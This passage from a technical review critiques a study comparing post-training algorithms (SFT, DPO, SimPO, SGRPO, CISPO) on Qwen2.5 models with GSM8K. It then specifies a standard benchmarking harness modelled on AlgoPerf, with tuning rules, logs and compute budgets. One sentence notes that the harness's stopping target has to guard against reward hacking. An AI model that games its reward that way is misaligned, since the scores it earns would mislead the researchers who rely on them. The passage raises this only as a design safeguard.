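| 3B, SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

At 3B, the untrained model gets most of the problems right but puts few answers in the required format. SFT raised its strict-match score by 7 points and lowered its flexible-match score by 19. Li writes that training partly fixes the format problem, because SFT halves the gap between the two scores. But about 70% of that reduction came from the fall in the flexible-match score.

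At 7B, SimPO drops from first place to fourth of five under flexible matching, and DPO becomes first. SimPO's lead over DPO under strict matching was 26 problems out of 1,319, about 1.4 standard errors if the two models' mistakes are independent, so it could also be due to chance.

Li acknowledges that format drives the reversal at 7B and suggests that training without a reference model encourages models to format answers on their own, but the evidence for this suggestion is thin. At 7B, SimPO is the only one of the five whose strict score is above its flexible one, but at 3B its strict score was the furthest below its flexible one of the three trained models. A strict score can exceed a flexible one when a model gives its answer in the right format and then keeps writing, so that the last number isn't the answer. SimPO may be doing this at 7B, and the released outputs would show whether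 it is.

At 1.5B, strict and flexible matching give the same order, so format doesn't explain the ranking there.

### A baseline that is too low

The untrained scores look wrong even before any comparison of algorithms. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives GSM8K scores for the same four models.

| Model size | Li, untrained (%) | Li, best trained (%) | Qwen, untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
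| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.5 | 49.6 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 58.0 | 73.2 |
| 3B, full fine-tuning | 10.7 | 18.4 | 86.7 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 |

At every size, Li's best trained model scored below Qwen's figure for the model before training. Qwen may have used more favourable prompts. nano-verl's *Algorithm Baselines* reports 36.4% for the untrained 0.5B model, which is below Qwen's figure but still above Li's best trained 0.5B model, and 56.7% after PPO. Much of what Li's models learned may therefore be how to answer in a way the scorer accepts.

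Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that most reported baselines well below the official or standardised scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. They point to answer formats, answer parsing, sampling temperature and length limits as things to fix before crediting a gain to training.

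Li argues that starting from chat models doesn't put preference losses at a disadvantage, since DPO gained 8 points and SimPO 10 at 7B. But those gains are measured from a baseline of 75.8%, and both would be drops if measured from Qwen's 91.6%.

### What else changed between 3B and 7B

Under strict matching, the untrained model scores 10.7% at 3B and 75.8% at 7B, while Qwen reports 86.7% and 91.6%. Li's two model sizes therefore differ mainly in how often the untrained model follows the format, so an algorithm that ranks last at 3B and first at 7B was tested on two quite different tasks.

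The switch to LoRA is another difference. Li added LoRA runs at 3B and concluded from a two-by-two comparison that size, not LoRA, caused the reversal. These runs can test whether LoRA alone is enough to make SimPO win on a smaller model. But the study lists no full fine-tuning runs at 7B, so we don't know whether SimPO would still win there without LoRA. The 3B runs also start from the model with the worst format problem.

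SGRPO, which won at 1.5B, is missing from both larger sizes because, according to Li, online training needs two GPUs per run. The 7B results therefore rank only the offline methods and can't show which algorithm is best. SGRPO was slightly behind the best offline methods at 0.5B, so its rank seems to depend on model size, but without SGRPO results above 1.5B, we can't tell whether its lead grows or disappears.

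The online results for CISPO also need an explanation before anyone relies on them. The algorithm scored 0.15% at 0.5B and 5.2% at 1.5B, far below the untrained models, while Khatri and colleagues found that it worked well on a larger model. Li reports that CISPO clipped 73% to 85% of the probability ratios and that the KL measurement failed. Ratios normally stay near 1 between updates, so the low scores look more like the result of a bug or an unstable configuration than a weakness of the algorithm.

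The estimate that model size changes scores by 50 points has similar problems. It matches the difference between the smallest and largest trained models, but the 3B models scored lower than the 0.5B ones. Qwen's own scores rise by 42 points from 0.5B to 7B, so size probably does affect GSM8K scores more than the loss function does. The one-point estimate for the loss function is harder to defend, because the variants' averages ranged from 11.5 points below DPO's to 4.1 points above it.

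### Tests on other tasks

The models were trained on GSM8K, so their MATH scores measure how well that training transfers. The scores ranged from 26.50% to 27.04%, a difference of 27 problems out of 5,000. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the range, so SimPO's rise from last on GSM8K to second on MATH is not evidence that it transfers better.

On the general reasoning tests, the untrained model averaged 59.30% and the trained ones between 59.01% and 59.48%. Brief training on word problems therefore probably has little effect on other abilities, whichever algorithm is used. Showing that the choice of algorithm matters less on MATH would require training on MATH.

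Li also lists the use of a single model family as a limitation. This matters especially for Qwen2.5, because *Reasoning or Memorization?* notes that surprising gains from reinforcement learning have appeared mostly on Qwen2.5 and seldom carry over to models like Llama.

### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| SGRPO is the best of the main algorithms at 1.5B | Well supported for this model, scorer and settings, at about 12 times the GPU-hours of SFT |
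| SimPO goes from worst to best at 7B | Unproven: one run, one scoring rule, and LoRA only at 7B |
| No DPO variant beats DPO | No variant passed the test, but gains of several points remain possible |
| SimPO is worse than DPO at 1.5B | Supported for β = 0.1, untested with its published settings |
| Algorithms matter mainly on the trained task | Untested, because every model trained on the same task |
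| Size matters more than the loss | Probably true on GSM8K, but the 50-to-1 ratio isn't reliable |

### Checks for any such paper

1. Compare the untrained model's score with its developer's figure. If the trained model is still below that figure, read some outputs before believing the gain.

2. Look at individual seeds. Scores that agree to the last digit probably come from the same run.

3. Count the independent runs behind the headline result, since a large total may include very few of them.

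4. Work out the smallest difference those runs could detect, using the paper's own spread and threshold, and look at the interval around the best result that missed significance.

5. Compare each baseline's settings with those in its original paper. Check that a parameter with the same name has the same meaning, and look at ratios such as γ/β as well as single values.

6. Rank the algorithms again with every other score in the appendix.

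7. For any trend, list everything that changed along with the variable in the title, including the training method and the missing algorithms.

8. On tasks outside training, check whether the untrained model scores within the same range as the trained ones. If it does, a narrow range doesn't show that the algorithms are equally good.

9. Investigate any established algorithm that ends up far below the untrained model. A bug in shared code may have affected the others less visibly.

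## What a standard harness must specify and what it would cost

Li's study needed so many checks because each research group still chooses its own rules for seeds, settings and scoring. A standard harness would set those rules before anyone trained a model. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for ordinary neural-network training, already does this, and its first two rounds are a good guide to which rules matter.

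### How AlgoPerf works

AlgoPerf compares optimisers, procedures such as Adam that use gradients to update a model's weights. A working group at MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023). The paper argues that progress had stalled because there was no convincing way to compare such algorithms. Entrants submit a few functions, including the update rule and the batch size, and can't change the model or the timing code. Every task has a target score on validation data, and the result is the time an algorithm takes to reach it on one type of machine.

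*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first competition, which used machines with eight V100 GPUs. The competition had two sets of tuning rules, eight main tasks and six held-out variants of those tasks. In the variants, the organisers changed details such as the activation function to catch algorithms that worked only on the main tasks.

- Under external tuning, an entrant supplied a range for each hyperparameter, the same for every task. The organisers drew five settings from those ranges, trained with each, and kept the fastest. They repeated this search five times with new seeds and took the median.
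- Under self-tuning, the organisers did no search, and any time the algorithm spent trying settings counted as training time.

An external entry therefore needed 5 × 5 × 14 = 350 training runs. Together, the runs for one entry took about 3,469 machine-hours on average, or nearly 28,000 GPU-hours. Scoring the whole competition took about 394,000 GPU-hours.

The overall score rewards reliability as well as speed. For each task, the organisers divide an entry's time by the fastest entry's time. They then plot the share of tasks on which the entry was within a factor $\tau$ of the fastest, and the score is the normalised area under that curve. Suppose $\tau$ runs from 1 to 4, and an algorithm is fastest on one of four tasks, takes 1.2 times as long as the fastest on another and 3 times as long on a third, and never reaches the last target. Its score is

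$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1.8 + 0.75 \times 1}{3} \approx 0.57$$

Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning. It was fastest on only two of the eight main tasks, but it reached the target on seven. On average it trained about 28% faster than the tuned baseline. Under self-tuning, only one entry beat the baseline.

Because the score is relative, one new entry can change everyone else's. The competition counted a run as a failure if it took more than four times as long as the fastest, and one very fast entry on a molecular task pushed several others over that limit. A harness should publish the raw times as well as the relative scores.

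### What the two rounds taught

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round, with 13 self-tuning entries, nine tasks and newer GPUs. Second place went to AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW, a standard version of Adam. The entry phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000. The slow average was therefore barely used, and the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. Readers of a leaderboard that listed only names would have credited the wrong algorithm. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth.

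The second round also shows how much a ranking depends on the tuning rule. The researchers tried 100 settings of each of four algorithms on all nine tasks. The speed score below is the time budget divided by the time to reach the target. For some unfinished runs, they extrapolated the time to reach the target.

| | NAdamW | Muon | DiLoCo | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single setting for all tasks | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
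| Best setting for each task | 1.51 | 1.97 | 1.28 | 1.40 |
| Share of settings that did very badly (%) | 70 | 71 | 1 | 85 |

Muon is clearly the best choice for someone who can tune on every task, while NAdamW is slightly better for someone who needs one setting for all tasks. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo had the highest expected score, because almost none of its settings failed. A harness should therefore report results at several tuning budgets, including no tuning.

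A single target can be just as misleading, because an entry that narrowly misses it gets no credit. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, the PyTorch version of Muon rose from sixth place to first.

For reinforcement learning, the target must also guard against reward hacking, so the clock should stop only when a held-out task score reaches the target while quality and diversity stay above set minimums. Time to a single target is still not enough, because the ranking can depend on the target. In Shen and colleagues' video experiments, a target of 7.5 would have favoured RPO, but only Flow-GRPO reached 8.2. Reporting the time to several targets and the score at a fixed final budget would show both results.

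A new harness would do better to start with one software framework for images and one for language, because supporting two frameworks caused engineering problems in the first round. Entrants could use JAX or PyTorch, which differ in their starting weights and in their default formulas for a common activation function. Speed gaps between the frameworks could reach 60% before the organisers optimised the PyTorch code, and it took them a great deal of work to bring most of the gaps within 12%.

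### The specification

The harness needs separate tracks for comparing losses and comparing complete recipes. In the table, "open" means that the entrant decides.

| Item | Loss track | Recipe track |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Fixed, with a hash | Fixed, with a hash |
| Reward | Fixed version | Fixed version |
| Training prompts | Fixed set and order | Fixed set, open order and filtering |
| Loss and its hyperparameters | Open | Open |
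| Learning rate and KL strength | Open, within the tuning budget | Open, within the tuning budget |
| Likelihood estimator | Fixed | Open |
| Training sampler, guidance and temperature | Fixed | Open |
| Trainable weights | Fixed | Open |
| Batch size and updates per batch | Fixed | Open |
| Precision and generation software | Fixed | Open |
| Budget for each run | Equal rollouts | Equal GPU-hours |
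| Tuning trials | Equal number | Equal number |
| Sampler, guidance and judges at evaluation | Fixed | Fixed |
| Test prompts | Hidden | Hidden |
| Container | Fixed | Fixed base, entrant adds code |
| Hardware class | Fixed | Fixed |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, so two groups can compare hashes to confirm that they started from identical weights. A container packages the operating system and libraries with the code. "Hardware class" means the type and number of GPUs and how they are connected.

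The loss track can't rank all losses together. Image losses that use the denoising path can't run with an ODE sampler, so they need their own division, apart from losses that use finished images. Offline losses need a third division, with a common dataset of base-model outputs scored by the common reward. Comparisons between divisions belong in the recipe track.

The harness should plot each score against the policy's measured drift from the base model. The KL coefficient β isn't comparable between losses, so giving every algorithm the same β wouldn't necessarily hold them equally close to the base model.

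Every entry must also leave a record.

| Log | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every tuning trial, with its settings and score | Readers can count the trials and calculate the expected best score |
| The seed for each source of randomness | A seed that changes nothing becomes visible |
| Rollouts, reward calls, updates and GPU-hours | Readers can compare algorithms on any budget |
| Failed runs and the reason for each failure | A collapse is a result, while a broken machine isn't |
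| Final weights and some earlier checkpoints | Others can rescore them with a better judge |
| Outputs for fixed prompts, with fixed starting noise for images | People can see changes that the scores miss |

*Open RL Benchmark* (2024), a public collection of tracked reinforcement-learning experiments, is a precedent for this kind of record. It stores system measurements and method-specific metrics as well as the reward. Storage is affordable, since an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB in 16-bit format and five checkpoints from each of 25 final runs would take 2 TB.

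The rules should also specify when evaluation happens. In the experiments for *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), evaluation ran alongside training, slowed it down, and skipped checkpoints when training got ahead. If algorithms were compared this way, a faster algorithm would have fewer of its checkpoints scored. It is simpler to save checkpoints at fixed rollout intervals and stop the clock while evaluating them.

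### Baselines, rewards and judges

The organisers need to maintain tuned baselines for each track, such as GRPO, online DPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning for language models, and Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT for image models. AlgoPerf tuned a separate baseline for each set of rules, which made the baselines hard to beat. The baselines should go through the same search as the entries, and their original developers should have a chance to correct the settings.

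Rewards and judges will go out of date as people find exploits and better models appear. The harness needs different rules for changing each, because a new reward requires new training and a new judge doesn't.

1. The reward stays the same for a whole round, even if someone finds an exploit. The organisers publish the exploit and add a measure that detects it.
2. A new reward starts a new version of the benchmark, and the organisers retrain the baselines on it. Scores from different versions never share a ranking.
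3. When a judge changes, the organisers rescore the saved weights with the new judge and publish both sets of scores.
4. Before the new judge replaces the old one, people label a sample of outputs from every entry, to check that neither judge favours one algorithm.

The harness should not copy how MLPerf Training, another MLCommons benchmark, scores repeated runs. MLPerf compares the speed of hardware and software. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, it drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest, and it adjusts results that needed fewer passes through the data than the reference. That makes sense when everyone uses the same algorithm and a quick run is just luck. When the benchmark compares algorithms, needing less data may be an algorithm's main advantage, and dropping the worst of five runs could hide a collapse.

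### What existing frameworks lack

No public framework for image, video or language models appears to meet the whole specification yet. Flow-Factory comes closest for images and video, and oxRL for language.

Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) present *AlignTune*, one of the newer language toolkits, as a way to run controlled comparisons with either of two training libraries, TRL or Unsloth, through one interface. MLPerf added a GRPO task in November 2026 in which systems train a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. NVIDIA (2026) reports a time of 10.44 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, or about 178 GPU-hours.

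| Framework | What it trains | What it already has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-Factory | Image and video models | Shared models, rewards and samplers | Tuning budget, repeated runs, hidden prompts, table of final scores |
| oxRL | Language models | Shared training code, statistical tests, public outputs | Equal tuning, independent seeds at every size, hidden prompts |
| AlignTune | Language models | Shared settings, rewards and evaluation | No stated tuning budget, seed rule or hidden prompts |
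| FlowRL | Robot-control policies | Shared networks, ten seeds for most results | Image and language models, learned judges |
| MLPerf's GRPO task | One language model | Timed runs to a common target | Any choice of algorithm |
| AlgoPerf | Supervised models | Fixed hardware, tuning rules, tuned baselines | Rollouts, rewards, judges |

The missing parts are mostly rules rather than software. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* already offers oxRL as a standing benchmark. A new algorithm needs only a loss function to use it, so the setup is very close to the loss track. Adding a search budget, a check that seeds work, and a private set of test prompts would take far less effort than writing the library did. Flow-Factory needs the same additions, and its trainers also need a common way to calculate advantages.

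### A worked budget

Suppose the harness compares five algorithms on one model with one reward. Each algorithm gets ten tuning trials and five final runs with new seeds, and a run takes 200 GPU-hours.

$$5 \times (10 + 5) \times 200 = 15{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

One combination of model and reward would take 15,000 GPU-hours, or $45,000 at Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour. Two-thirds of that is for tuning. Using two models and two rewards would make four combinations and bring the total to 60,000 GPU-hours, or $180,000.

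The figure of 200 GPU-hours is realistic for a medium-sized experiment. It is enough for about 1,090 training steps at the speed that Ping and colleagues measured for FLUX.1-dev with cached prompts. The language-model runs in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* had budgets of 264 or 360 GPU-hours for each of eight learners. The runs in Li's study averaged only about one GPU-hour, and at that rate the same design would cost $225.

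The next table compares different splits between tuning and final runs. It assumes that scores vary by 2 points between runs, that each of four algorithms is compared with one baseline, and that a Bonferroni correction covers the four tests. The last column gives the smallest true difference that the tests would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Tuning trials | Final runs | GPU-hours | Detectable difference (points) |
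|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 13,000 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 15,000 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 15,000 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 20,000 | 3.3 |

Cutting the final runs from five to three saves only 13% of the compute and makes the test much weaker. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended three repeats instead of five after the first AlgoPerf competition, but each of their repeats included a full search, so the change would save 40%. Here, moving five trials per algorithm from tuning to final runs requires no extra compute and makes the comparison much more sensitive, but the five remaining tuning trials might miss an algorithm's good settings.

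### Ways to cut the cost

Early stopping, smaller models and LoRA can all reduce the 15,000 GPU-hours. The table assumes that compute is proportional to model size.

| Design | Tuning | Final runs | Total GPU-hours | Saving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Stop every trial at 30% | 3,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 47 |
| Tune on a model a quarter of the size | 2,500 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 50 |
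| Do everything on the smaller model | 2,500 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 75 |
| Use LoRA throughout | 8,333 | 4,167 | 12,500 | 17 |

Early stopping is probably the best of these options because short runs ranked DPO settings well for Mahadik and colleagues, but it can discard a good setting that starts slowly. A cautious version stops all ten trials at 30% and lets the best three finish. The total is then 10,100 GPU-hours, a third less than the full design.

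The harness should not use short runs to eliminate algorithms. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite research in which Muon does best in shorter language-model training runs, but two other optimisers overtake it in longer ones. The organisers of the first AlgoPerf round also considered a qualifying set of tasks that needed less compute, and using only that set would have changed the rankings substantially.

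Tuning on a smaller model saves about as much but is riskier, because good settings transferred poorly between model sizes in the same study. Running the whole comparison on the smaller model shows only how the algorithms compare on that model, and a small model may never earn any reward.

LoRA reduces memory use more than compute. Generating rollouts takes just as long, because the full network still has to run. In an update, LoRA mainly avoids calculating gradients for the frozen weights, which is about a third of the work. If updates take up half of a run, the total compute saving is about a sixth. Full fine-tuning with Adam typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, while frozen 16-bit weights need 14 GB. This can let a group take part with one GPU instead of several.

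A ranking obtained with LoRA may not hold under full fine-tuning. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, the two methods gave similar scores at 3 billion parameters: 18.0% and 18.4% for SFT, and 16.0% and 14.4% for DPO. But most answers at that size failed the format check, so this is weak evidence. A reasonable compromise is to use LoRA for the whole comparison and repeat the top two algorithms with full fine-tuning. Five runs of each algorithm, at 200 GPU-hours per run, would add 2,000 GPU-hours, plus any retuning of the learning rate.

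### Is reliable benchmarking affordable?

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that rigorous benchmarking of reinforcement learning often takes too much computation to be practical. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 classic test environments, with about 334,000 runs per algorithm-environment pair, to closely estimate the true distribution of scores. They then simulated the conclusions researchers would draw from smaller experiments, using 1,000 datasets at each sample size from 10 to 1,000 seeds.

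Jordan and colleagues found that bootstrap confidence intervals became trustworthy only at around 100 seeds per algorithm and environment when every environment had equal weight. The intervals were still about 0.15 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. The team also tried a weighting that stops an algorithm from winning just because the chosen environments suit it. With that weighting, finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more.

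At 200 GPU-hours a run, 100 seeds for each of five algorithms would take 100,000 GPU-hours, or $300,000, before any tuning. With 1,000 seeds each, the cost would be $3 million, which nobody is likely to pay for one model and one reward.

The figure of 100 seeds doesn't apply directly to the harness. It comes from confidence intervals for eight algorithms across many environments, which used a strict correction for the number of pairs and a bootstrap method that works badly on small samples. A planned comparison with one baseline needs fewer runs if the difference is large or the scores vary little. If the scores have a spread of half a point, the five final runs in the worked budget could detect a difference of 1.3 points.

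But the objection holds for close contests. If two algorithms are one point apart and scores vary by two points, the harness can't rank them at a reasonable cost and should report a tie. That result would still be useful, because a developer could then choose the cheaper or simpler algorithm.

Sharing results also reduces the total compute needed. Suppose ten research groups each compare a new algorithm with the same four baselines. They would use 150,000 GPU-hours in total if every group tuned and trained everything itself, but 42,000 if the baselines were run once and each group added only its own algorithm.

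Jordan and colleagues recommend more of what they call scientific testing, meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. They found such experiments in 35% of the empirical papers at a major 2022 conference, and benchmarks in 91%. For systems too large to train repeatedly, they suggest pausing a run, changing one component, training briefly, measuring the effect and resetting. A researcher could do this with an image model by freezing it halfway through training and calculating the gradient many times with each likelihood estimator. This would take a few GPU-hours and show which estimator is noisier. Finding out which one produces the better final model would still require a harness.

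### Does a fixed harness favour its own baselines?

If the organisers choose the batch size, noise level and number of denoising steps by tuning Flow-GRPO, algorithms similar to Flow-GRPO will have an advantage. Performance targets can be biased in the same way. Only one external entry in the first AlgoPerf round could reliably reach the target on ResNet, an image classifier. Kasimbeg and colleagues suspect that the search used to set that target happened to suit the task.

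Mature code also gives an algorithm an advantage. The two Muon entries in the second AlgoPerf round scored 0.28 and 0.42. Most of the gap came from hyperparameters, but part came from dividing Muon's extra calculations among the GPUs instead of repeating them on each one. A new reinforcement-learning algorithm will seldom have had that kind of engineering. Reporting the number of rollouts needed to reach the target alongside GPU-hours would show whether an algorithm is slow because it learns slowly or because its code is slow.

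The recipe track removes much of the bias, since entrants can replace almost every shared setting. In the loss track, the organisers could run each loss under two sets of shared settings, each tuned for a different baseline. This would double the compute, but winning under both would be much stronger evidence that a loss is better. Some bias would remain because, for instance, a method that differentiates through the reward can't enter if the harness returns only a number for each output.

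### Overfitting to a public target

Once a benchmark matters, researchers will adjust their algorithms until they do well on it. Limiting the official search to ten trials doesn't prevent this, because an entrant can run hundreds of trials beforehand and submit a narrow search range around the best settings.

Hidden test prompts protect against memorising the test, but they don't stop entrants from tuning to the public model and reward. Generating four images for each of 1,000 prompts with each of 25 final models, at five seconds an image, would take about 140 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the worked budget.

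AlgoPerf addressed that problem with held-out variants of its main tasks. An entry that failed a variant lost its score on the matching main task. Without the variants, only two entries would have changed places in the ranking. Kasimbeg and colleagues concluded that the variants probably weren't worth the compute and staff time, though they may have discouraged overfitting. An option that needs less of both is to announce one new model and reward after the deadline and test only the top two algorithms on them. With the full search, this would take 6,000 GPU-hours.

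Luck will inflate the top score on a leaderboard even if nobody overfits, just as it inflates the score of the best tuning trial. If 20 equally good algorithms each have five final runs, and scores vary by 2 points between runs, the leader's average will be about 1.7 points above its true value. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies a related problem in language-model tests, checking for eleven models whether a reported gap between a tuned system and the default has the right sign. The leaderboard should replace the winner's original score with the average of five new runs on unused prompts, which would take 1,000 GPU-hours.
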